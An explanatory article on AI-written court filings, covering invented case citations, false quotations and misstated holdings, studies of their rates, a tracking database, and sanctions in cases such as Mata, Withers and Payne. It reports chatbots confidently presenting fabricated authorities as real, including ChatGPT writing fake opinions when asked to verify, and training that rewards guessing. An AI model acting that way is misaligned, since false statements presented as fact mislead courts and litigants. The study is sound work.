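# AI-Generated Advocacy in Courts and the Rules That Police It

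## How courts rely on advocates, and what AI changed

AI-generated advocacy is legal argument that a lawyer or litigant produces with an artificial intelligence system and submits to a court. Lawyers and people without lawyers use these systems to research the law, find earlier decisions and sometimes write whole filings. Some of these filings cite cases that do not exist, quote words that no judge wrote, or misstate what real cases held. Judges have responded with fines, rules on disclosure and checking, and limits on AI-generated evidence. The errors matter because courts have never been able to check everything that advocates tell them.

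Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries follow an adversarial system, in which opposing parties present the law and the facts and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. The U.S. Supreme Court showed how far this limits judges in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, who ran an immigration consulting firm, had appealed against her conviction with arguments about her own conduct. The appeal judges invited three outside organisations to argue a much broader free-speech question that she had never raised, and struck down the statute on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out their ruling. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called the principle "supple, not ironclad", and in criminal cases judges have mostly departed from it to protect people without lawyers. As a rule, judges may look past the parties' exact arguments but may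 not replace their case with a different one.

### The path of a motion

Suppose an employer wants a US federal court to dismiss a former employee's claim because she sued too late. (Procedures in other common-law courts differ in the details.) The employer's lawyer files a motion, which is a request for a court order. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* require a written motion to give its grounds "with particularity" and name the order it seeks. The lawyer also files a brief, a written argument that cites authorities, in this case the statute that sets the deadline and earlier decisions that applied it. The lawyer who signs the brief has the first and fullest duty to check it.

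The employee's lawyer then files a brief in reply. Nobody has a better motive to find a flaw in the employer's argument, and a careful opponent will read the cases it depends on. The lawyer has less reason to check the other citations. Many support points that no one disputes, and the client pays for each hour spent looking them up, according to *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. One lawyer told the ABA Journal that in the past, lawyers may have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or went beyond a routine point. Judges have begun to ask more of opposing lawyers. "We rely on the bar so much in what we do," a New York appeal judge, Hector LaSalle, told a lawyer who had not reported an opponent's false authorities.

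Both briefs go to the judge's chambers, where a law clerk, a lawyer who works for the judge, often reads them first. The clerk may write a bench memo, which Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), a writing guide for clerks and interns, describes as an analysis of the parties' arguments and the relevant law, sometimes with a recommendation. Clerks start from the briefs, but the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* tells them to check the relevance and accuracy of the lawyers' citations and to search for controlling decisions the lawyers missed. Clerks have limited hours, however, and the Center expects less thorough research for a bench memo than for an opinion.

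The judge reads the papers, perhaps holds a hearing, and rules. In a 2025 decision that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, Judge Laurie Miller of Minnesota described how the court looked up the key cases and read them to decide whether it agreed with the parties' interpretation. The court found citations to cases that did not exist, but only after the hearing had ended, and the opposing lawyer had not looked up the cases.

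The losing side may appeal, usually to a panel of three judges. If all three agree that oral argument would not help, they can decide the case from the briefs and the record alone. An appeal brings new briefs and more readers, and so another chance to catch a false authority, but many rulings on motions are never appealed.

### Why a citation matters, and why judges trust it

In a common-law system, earlier decisions are a source of law. A federal appeals court's published opinions are binding, which means that the trial judges below it and its own later panels must follow them. Other decisions, such as those from another region, can only persuade. Even in a binding case, only the holding, the ruling on the point that decided the case, is binding. Lawyers distinguish it from dicta, the judge's other remarks.

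A lawyer who cites a case is therefore making a claim about what the law is and telling the reader where to check it. The citation "678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)" refers to a 2023 decision by a federal trial court in New York, found at page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement. If the citation is false and the judge relies on it, the damage can outlast the case, because later lawyers can cite the judgment. Judge Miller wrote that fake citations threaten "the integrity of the common law".

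Something close to this happened by accident. The decision at that address is *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case of invented authorities, and the judge attached one of the invented opinions to it as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two major legal research databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded the full text of the fake opinion as though it were law, then removed it within a few days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, to describe the danger. That is somewhat reassuring, but this fake carried a watermark telling readers not to cite it.

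Before AI, judges had decent reasons to accept a routine citation without reading the case. The lawyer had signed the brief and would probably want that court to believe them again. The opponent stood to gain by exposing a fraud. Inventing a case was also harder than finding one, because a forger had to make up the parties, court, volume and page, and one visit to the library would expose the fake. Lawyers did stretch what cases held, but a citation in proper form was good evidence that the case existed and that somebody had looked at it.

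### What a signature and the duty of candour promise

Under Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs a paper and presents it to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. A judge who finds a breach may impose a sanction, such as a fine, but no heavier than is needed to deter a repetition.

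The promise made by signing a court filing covers effort as well as honesty. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher of trade directories accused a rival of copying. The publisher had planted errors in its listings, and it told the court that ten of them had appeared in the rival's directory. The judge's law clerk spent one hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error. The publisher had not lied, but its staff had compiled the list badly and nobody had checked it. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld sanctions. It held that signers have a personal responsibility they cannot delegate, and that they are judged by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they sincerely believed.

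Lawyers also owe a duty of candour, which means they must not mislead the court about law or fact. The American Bar Association's model *Rule 3.3* forbids lawyers to "knowingly" make a false statement of law or fact to a court, or to leave a material one uncorrected. It also requires them to disclose binding authority directly against their client if they know of it and the other side has not mentioned it. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that this applies even when the opponent has simply overlooked the case. Lawyers do not have to be neutral, however. Under the official comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3*, an advocate need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law" but must recognise the authorities that exist.

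The two duties apply differently to AI errors. A lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real has not knowingly lied, and so may not have breached the duty of candour unless the lawyer learns the truth and fails to correct the record. But the lawyer has very likely broken the promise made by signing the filing, because a reasonable lawyer would have looked up the case. Self-represented litigants make the same promise, but the professional rules for lawyers do not apply to them.

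Some legal systems rely less on advocates. In the inquisitorial systems of much of continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry into the facts, and under an old maxim that the court knows the law, the parties need not prove it. In a footnote to *Sineneng-Smith*, Ginsburg quoted a 1960 comparison by a scholar named Kaplan, who described American procedure as setting energetic lawyers against each other before "a detached judge", and German procedure as relying on a more paternal judge and less combative lawyers. A false citation should do less harm where the judge must establish the law anyway, though a busy judge in any system may rely on a well-written brief.

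### What a language model does when someone asks for a brief

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. When asked to argue that a claim was filed too late, it writes the brief one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. The text such models learn from includes briefs and judgments, so their output has the structure and tone of competent legal work, and often the substance.

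When a brief calls for a case citation, a language model will likely produce text in the form of one. If the right case appeared often in the training text, the model will probably reproduce it. If not, it can produce plausible party names and a plausible volume and page number for a case that nobody ever decided, and nothing in the prose shows that the citation is fake. Researchers use the term hallucination for false content that a model presents as true. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinations, told AFP for *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that fake legal citations are easy to generate because citations always follow the same format. Some legal products retrieve real documents from a database and give them to the model before it writes. Charlotin's data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable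 than general chatbots, but they still hallucinate.

### Cheap argument, expensive checking

A polished brief used to take a trained person many hours to write. That limited how many briefs people filed and gave readers some reason to think that someone had put work into a well-made argument. Anyone can now use a model to produce a polished brief in minutes.

Checking a brief has not sped up as much as writing one. One search shows whether a case exists, but to confirm a quotation, someone must find the words in the opinion. Judging whether the case supports the argument takes careful reading, and finding what the brief left out means researching the question afresh. Software helps most with the easier checks. Westlaw, for example, sells a tool that lists the authorities in an uploaded brief and flags possible errors. The Volokh Conspiracy observed that a lawyer still has to review the flags,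 separate fabrications from typos and write up the result, all at the client's expense.

A judge may have to check a brief more carefully than the lawyer who filed it, as a case from Louisiana shows. AFP reported that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in a single motion that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. The lawyer's clerk had caught other faulty quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer had then asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards fined the lawyer $1,000 but also granted part of the motion. A false citation does not make the argument wrong, so the judge must still decide the question, with less help from the brief.

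Judges have little time to check citations. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in an order of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). State courts may have even less time. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a Stanford Law School panel where speakers described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and said three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. Many of those cases have no opposing lawyer to check citations.

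### From 2023 to late 2026

*AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) begins its account with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The main events since then are as follows.

- June 2023: a New York federal judge sanctions the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.
- November 2023: a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, proposes that lawyers certify either that they used no AI or that they reviewed its output, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).
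- May 2025: the federal trial court for southern Texas warns lawyers and litigants against unchecked AI output, Bloomberg Government reported.
- May 2026: the committee that drafts federal evidence rules declines to advance two proposals on AI, as Mondaq noted in *Federal evidence rulemaking on AI hits pause*.
- June 2026: a Mississippi federal judge sanctions lawyers on both sides of one case for citing non-existent cases, by AFP's account.
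- June 2026: a Florida rule on what filers vouch for takes effect across the state, according to the National Law Review.
- September 2026: three Florida appeal judges rebuke a family lawyer for AI-written "frivolous, scattershot arguments", a phrase that Wilkins (2026) quoted in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*.
- November 2026: the Tenth Circuit becomes the first federal appeals court to require human review of every filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026) reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.
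- 30 November 2026: Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of Illinois bars lawyers and litigants from using AI while they argue in her courtroom.

Rosenstengel's order followed a hearing in an employment case. *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer answered nearly all of the judge's questions by reading a chatbot's replies from a phone, with no sign of pausing to assess them. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) describes the order as a bar on using AI to formulate "real-time answers". Oral questioning is one of the easier checks available to a judge, because an advocate who does not understand the brief tends to falter when pressed, but it tests much less when the advocate is reading out a machine's answers.

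Courts have long supervised specialist lawyers who know more about a case than the judge does by requiring signatures, relying on opponents to challenge them and threatening punishment. These methods depend on advocates writing at human speed and usually knowing when they are making something up. With AI, judges have to supervise advocates who may know more, write faster and make errors that take a lot of work to find. AI safety researchers face the same problem. They use the term scalable oversight for the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. In one of their proposals, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge.

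## How false citations arise and how many reach courts

Suppose a lawyer who wants a late employment claim dismissed asks a chatbot with no link to a legal database for a case on the point. The model starts with a party name, because a name usually comes next. It produces an employee's surname, "v.", and a company name. It then adds a volume number in the right range, which it has learned from other citations, followed by "F.3d" (the third series of the Federal Reporter), a page number, a court and a year. If the lawyer wants a quotation, the model writes one in the language judges use about deadlines. It generates each part to fit the parts before it, without looking up a decision.

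The risk of a false citation is greatest with obscure rulings, which the training text may hardly mention, and newer models cite more of them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, cited mostly landmark cases, which had been cited a median of more than 500 times. For its successor, GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Lesser-known cases can fit an argument better, but they are harder to check.

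*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Adam Kalai and colleagues, which argues that training encourages a model to guess when it could say that it knows of no such case. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model tuned to score well therefore learns to guess, even though a wrong guess in a brief does far more harm than a blank.

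Demir tested how often current models guess about legal authority. Each question gave the model a passage from a court opinion, with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and a list of holdings to choose from. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was wrong 81% of the time. These were cheaper models with little or no reasoning time, and the multiple-choice format may itself encourage guessing, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models would err in a real brief. But they do show that current models still guess, as early chatbots did.

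### Asking the model to check itself

A lawyer who doubts a citation may ask the same chatbot whether the case is real. If the model still can't consult a source, its second answer comes from the same learned patterns as the first. The citation is also now part of the conversation, and a natural continuation treats it as real. When the opposing side and the judge questioned the cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had written those too, and that they contained further false citations.

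Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, then asked GPT-5 to find them. Without lookup tools, it found 58% of the errors, and only 37% of the passages it flagged were planted errors. With legal and web search, it found 84%. The errors were not GPT-5's own, so this measures self-checking only indirectly, but it suggests that reliable checking depends on access to the sources, which a chatbot has when it opens the opinion but not when it simply replies that the case exists.

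People can also pick up a false citation without opening a chatbot, because search engines now show AI-written answers. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search, according to the excerpt reproduced by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

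### Invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented opinion that the judge attached to his decision in *Mata*, is a fabricated citation. It supposedly came from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which never decided such a case. Other fabrications borrow a real address. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Anyone who looks up those numbers will find a genuine decision, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

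A false quotation attributes invented words to a real opinion. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, a federal case in Colorado, the plaintiff cited the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* for a quotation about courts' inherent power to keep order and punish "bad-faith litigation conduct". *Chambers* is a leading case on that power, but it does not contain the quoted sentence. Even if the legal point is correct, such an error misleads the judge about what the earlier court said and how firmly it said it.

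A misrepresented authority is a real case that a filing or lawyer describes incorrectly. A defence lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, in a Pennsylvania federal court, told the judge that a state appeals court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Liu and colleagues report that *Blackwell* contains nothing on the point. The usual quick checks do not catch this kind of error. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation service, will find the case, and a skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

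A single filing can contain all of these. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

Misrepresentation is hard to detect even when the reader has the full opinion. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, along with short claims about what each decision said. The models labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not found in the text. The best reached 97% accuracy, but models still marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they had more trouble with missing support than with contradiction. That makes sense, because a reader can point to a sentence that contradicts a claim but has to check the whole opinion to establish that support is missing. Accuracy fell most when the researchers inserted a plausible precedent that the decision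 never mentioned. An AI wrote the test claims, so the error rates may not carry over to real briefs.

### Why a legal database does not remove the errors

Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database using the lawyer's question and copies the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer that draws on those passages and cites them. Because these passages come from real opinions, the model is less likely to invent one. Leading services went further, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, claiming that their products "avoid" hallucinations and guaranteeing "hallucination-free" legal citations.

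But each step can fail. The search may miss the controlling decision, or return one from another state that uses the same vocabulary. A passage may come from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject. The model can overstate what a good passage supports, or add a sentence that no passage supports. And if the lawyer's question contains a mistaken assumption, the model may accept it and build on it.

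Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, published the first assessment of such commercial products. They preregistered their test questions, committing to them before seeing the results, and defined how to separate hallucinations from accurate answers. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) attributes the lower rate to Lexis+ AI and the higher to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and gives 43% for GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but by much less than advertised. The figures are now dated. The researchers released their first version in 2024, and a later LLRX article, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution because the products they tested appear to be older versions.

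The more recent *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested systems built for research and not sold to lawyers. It combined two search methods with four language models and analysed their answers to 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law, though unsupported claims are not always false. The most reliable system paired GPT-5 with a keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims on the data protection questions lacked support, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, and one answer in five included an unsupported claim.

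A system's search method and its model also affect each other. When the researchers replaced keyword search with one that matches passages by meaning, GPT-5's share of flawed answers on data protection rose from 20% to 36%. For Mixtral, an older model, the same change reduced the share of flawed answers on the civil code from 41% to 14%. A buyer therefore learns little about a product from the name of its model.

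Errors from commercial tools reach courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Demir cites an October 2026 order from a New York federal court on filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Error rates in newer models

General chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, though not steadily. A 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). In a test closer to what people file, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between 2023 and 2025, then checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About 25% of citations from the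 early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

These rates cover only invented cases and mismatched names, and counting false quotations and misstated holdings would raise them. But the requests imitated filings that courts had already flagged, which may make them harder than ordinary work. GPT-5.1 is also about a year old, and the study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

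Even a low rate of false citations adds up over a whole brief, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average. If the errors fell at random, about 74% of such briefs would contain at least one, compared with 22% at GPT-4o's best rate.

### Charlotin's database

Most published figures on how many false citations reach courts come from the database that Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The decision must also discuss the party's AI use in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions as a "judgment call". A finding can be tentative. In an Australian entry from 2023, the court called a self-represented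 man's authorities fictitious and said only that he may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, as Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The total more than tripled in eleven months. The October figure in the table comes from Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data and analysed a download of the database.

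| Date | Decisions listed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The entries come from dozens of countries, but 1,492 of the 2,184 in the October download, or 68%, were American. Charlotin told Robert that US coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there, which partly explains the American share. Vaquill counted 885 US entries from self-represented litigants and 587 from lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 before the download.

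### Are the errors falling, or changing?

Quarterly case counts have fallen since the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of that fall is probably due to decisions being added to the database late. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025. By 19 October 2026, on Demir's figures, it held 939 from before 2026, so more than 200 had been added late. Late additions for the first quarter of 2026 have had almost eight months to arrive, while those for the third have had less than two. The count also depends on how much work one person can keep doing. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the work was "starting to feel a bit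 too much".

Subtler errors seem to be making up a larger share of false citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Demir counted 933 matters in Charlotin's database, 42% of the total, in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. That share indicates how common misrepresentation is, but it does not establish a trend, since *Mata* already contained seven examples in 2023. A shift would fit the technology, because search helps AI tools find real cases more than it helps them describe those cases correctly. It would also make the database a worse guide to how common errors are, because a judge who finds that a case exists may not check whether it was described accurately.

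### Why the count is not an error rate

No court counts AI-assisted filings, so the rate of false citations among them can't be calculated. The number of such filings is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. If AI use is growing while the number of detected errors holds steady, the rate of detected errors per AI-assisted filing is falling. The missing count also makes it hard to compare groups. Self-represented litigants account for the most cases on the US list, but that may be because they file more AI-written documents, check them less, or face opponents who are quicker to complain.

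Comparisons between tools have the same problem. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. It is impossible to tell from these counts which product is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

The count of errors is also incomplete, because an error enters the database only if someone notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. UNC Law Library called it "somewhat chilling" that researchers see only the people who got caught. Charlotin is less worried and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The count alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it leaves out the errors that everyone missed.

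The total is also not a count of sanctions, because some entries record only a warning or an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why the court should not punish them. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries were marked with a professional sanction and 158 listed a dollar figure above $1.

Different searches of the same courts also produce different totals. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library checked the two main research platforms for US decisions that carried a warning about unverified citations, and found 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, compared with Charlotin's 1,058 US cases. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries by including suspected and disputed incidents. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone and found at least 25 cases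 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, some involving witness statements instead of citations, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

Trackers can overcount as well. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. A tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out.

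*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which produced a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The audit could look for errors that no reader had reported because the papers and their references were available in bulk. A better estimate for courts could come from checking every citation in a random sample of filings. But the US federal court system charges by the page for documents, and the free collections of opinions have gaps, so a case missing from them may still be real.

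## How false citations are caught, and how they slip through

A reader can test a citation by looking up whether the case exists, searching the opinion for the quoted words, and reading it to see whether it supports the claim. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, which summarizes work by Liu and colleagues, divides citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup exposes a case that does not exist, or a volume and page number that belong to a different case. The checker needs the opinion itself to find a wrong page reference, an altered quotation or a misrepresented holding.

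Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities and quotes from each. The times below are illustrative.

| Test | Time per authority | Time for all 30 | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 1 minute | 30 minutes | Invented cases, mismatched names |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours | Invented or altered quotations |
| Does the case support the claim? | 15 minutes | 7.5 hours | Misrepresented cases |

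If a lawyer charges $300 an hour, the client pays $150 for the first test and $2,250 for the last. The drafter, a co-signing lawyer, the opponent and a law clerk each decide how much to check. If all four read all 30 cases, they spend a total of 30 hours, mostly repeating each other's work, so each is tempted to assume that someone else has checked the cases.

The one-minute test catches only the most obvious errors, because it doesn't involve reading what the court decided. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) listed the bad citations in a brief that a divorce lawyer had filed in the Georgia Court of Appeals. Of the 15 cases cited, seven did not exist and four were real but irrelevant to the lawyer's point. At the times in the table, looking up all 15 would take 15 minutes and reveal the seven invented cases, or about two minutes per error. Reading the eight real cases would take two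 more hours and reveal the four irrelevant ones, or half an hour per error.

Even looking up a citation takes some care. The same brief gave two citations for an invented case called *Miller v. Miller*. One of them leads to a real Georgia criminal appeal, *Miller v. State*. Someone in a hurry could see the name Miller and move on to the next case.

### Lawyers who sign without reading

The drafter can run all three tests with less effort than anyone else, because the drafter knows what each case is meant to prove and should have read it anyway. But checking uses up much of the time that the AI saved. A drafter who skips it keeps that time and faces consequences only if someone notices.

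In a 2026 sanctions order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi described how lawyers on both sides failed to check their citations. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. His lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, used an AI program called First Drafts to write a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The city's lawyer, Kathryn Williams, cited four nonexistent cases, which came from a research tool her Texas firm had recently acquired. Aycock found that Williams knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law. The firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output, but Williams was a partner, and the firm evidently relied on her to comply without supervision.

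Each filing also carried a second lawyer's signature. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi lets a lawyer from another state appear only alongside a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who remains responsible for the conduct of the case. Local counsel can run the same tests as the drafter and face the same penalties. But a second full reading adds to the client's bill, and asking for one can look like distrust of a colleague. Withers's local counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. The city's local counsel, Mark McClinton, had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and did not know she was filing these. Neither knew the drafters were using AI. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

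The remaining check was opposing counsel, who had a strong motive to look for errors but would have had to charge their own clients for the search. In *Withers*, neither side reported the other's invented cases, and none of the four lawyers knew about their own until they received the court's order. Aycock raised the matter herself after the court could not find six of the cited authorities.

Her order led to a fuller check, which turned up subtler errors. Ridgeway went through every citation that Withers's side had filed since the case arrived in Mississippi and found misstatements of law, a fake quotation, and a second filing that contained one of the invented cases. Williams maintained that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck".

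Looking up the six cases before filing would have taken a few minutes. Because no one did this, Aycock could not rule on the city's motion for summary judgment, held a hearing on the citations, and cancelled the trial set for March 2026. She then removed all four lawyers from the case, so both clients had to find new ones.

### Judges who adopt a party's draft

Law clerks can run all three tests too, and they have good reason to, since an error they miss may appear under their judge's name. They are most likely to notice an invented case, because they usually have to open a case to use it, and an invented one can't be opened. The court in *Withers* was unusually well placed to notice because three of the city's invented decisions had supposedly come from that court. One of them, *Buckner v. Walker*, had "SA" in its case number, as *Withers* does, which would have made it one of Aycock's own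 cases.

The judge makes the final decision in the trial court and can concentrate on the few authorities that decide the case. But in many American courts the judge asks one side, often the winner, to write a proposed order, which the judge may edit and then sign. This saves the judge a lot of writing, but it also turns one party's argument, with whatever errors it contains, into the court's ruling.

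In *Shahid*, Sufyan Esaam had obtained a divorce after giving notice by publication, a public announcement that courts allow when a spouse cannot be found. His former wife, Nimat Shahid, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases. None of them appears to exist, and looking up any one would have exposed the problem. The judge refused to reopen the divorce in an order that Lynch appears to have prepared, which cited two of the seven cases.

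Shahid pointed out the two fake cases when she appealed. Lynch did not answer the point and filed the brief with 11 bad citations. Watkins made no finding about who put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

The fake cases also changed how the appeal court treated the ruling. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that two non-existent cases in the order were enough to rebut that presumption, and sent the matter back for a new hearing. If Lynch had cited real but irrelevant cases, the presumption would probably have been harder for Shahid to overcome.

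On appeal, several judges and their clerks work on the same papers. They can apply all three tests, and they have strong reasons to be careful because lower courts must follow the opinions they publish. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the judges in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) found more than 24 fake citations, along with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and cases that did not support the lawyers' claims. But an appeal court sees only the cases that someone appeals, and by then the parties may have lost months.

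The most serious failure of this kind came in a murder case. Hannah Payne, sentenced in Georgia to life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The trial judge signed a version of that order in September 2025. Law&Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages and the final one 33, so someone had edited it, but the false citations remained. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge.

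The errors came out at the Georgia Supreme Court in March 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quoted Chief Justice Nels Peterson telling Leslie that at least five of the cited cases did not exist and at least five more did not support the point. Leslie replied that the judge's order was a revised version of hers. Peterson answered that her earlier brief cited the same non-existent cases.

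In *Payne v. State*, no single check found every false citation, even though a murder conviction was at stake and the state's highest court was asking the questions. Justice Land (2026) wrote that the court first listed nine bad citations in the trial judge's order. When it told Leslie to explain them, she identified twelve more in her trial court briefs. The justices then found at least one that she had missed. Two of these later discoveries were also in the judge's order, bringing its total to at least eleven. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

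Land complained about the time the justices had spent discovering the misconduct, and did not mention any objection from Payne's lawyers. The readers inside the prosecutor's office had not caught the errors either. The district attorney's name was on the briefs, and the court admonished her office and suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. Two justices disagreed about admonishing the office. Justice LaGrua wrote that a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". Any large legal office works that way, but this means that a senior lawyer's name on a brief may be weak evidence that the lawyer has checked it.

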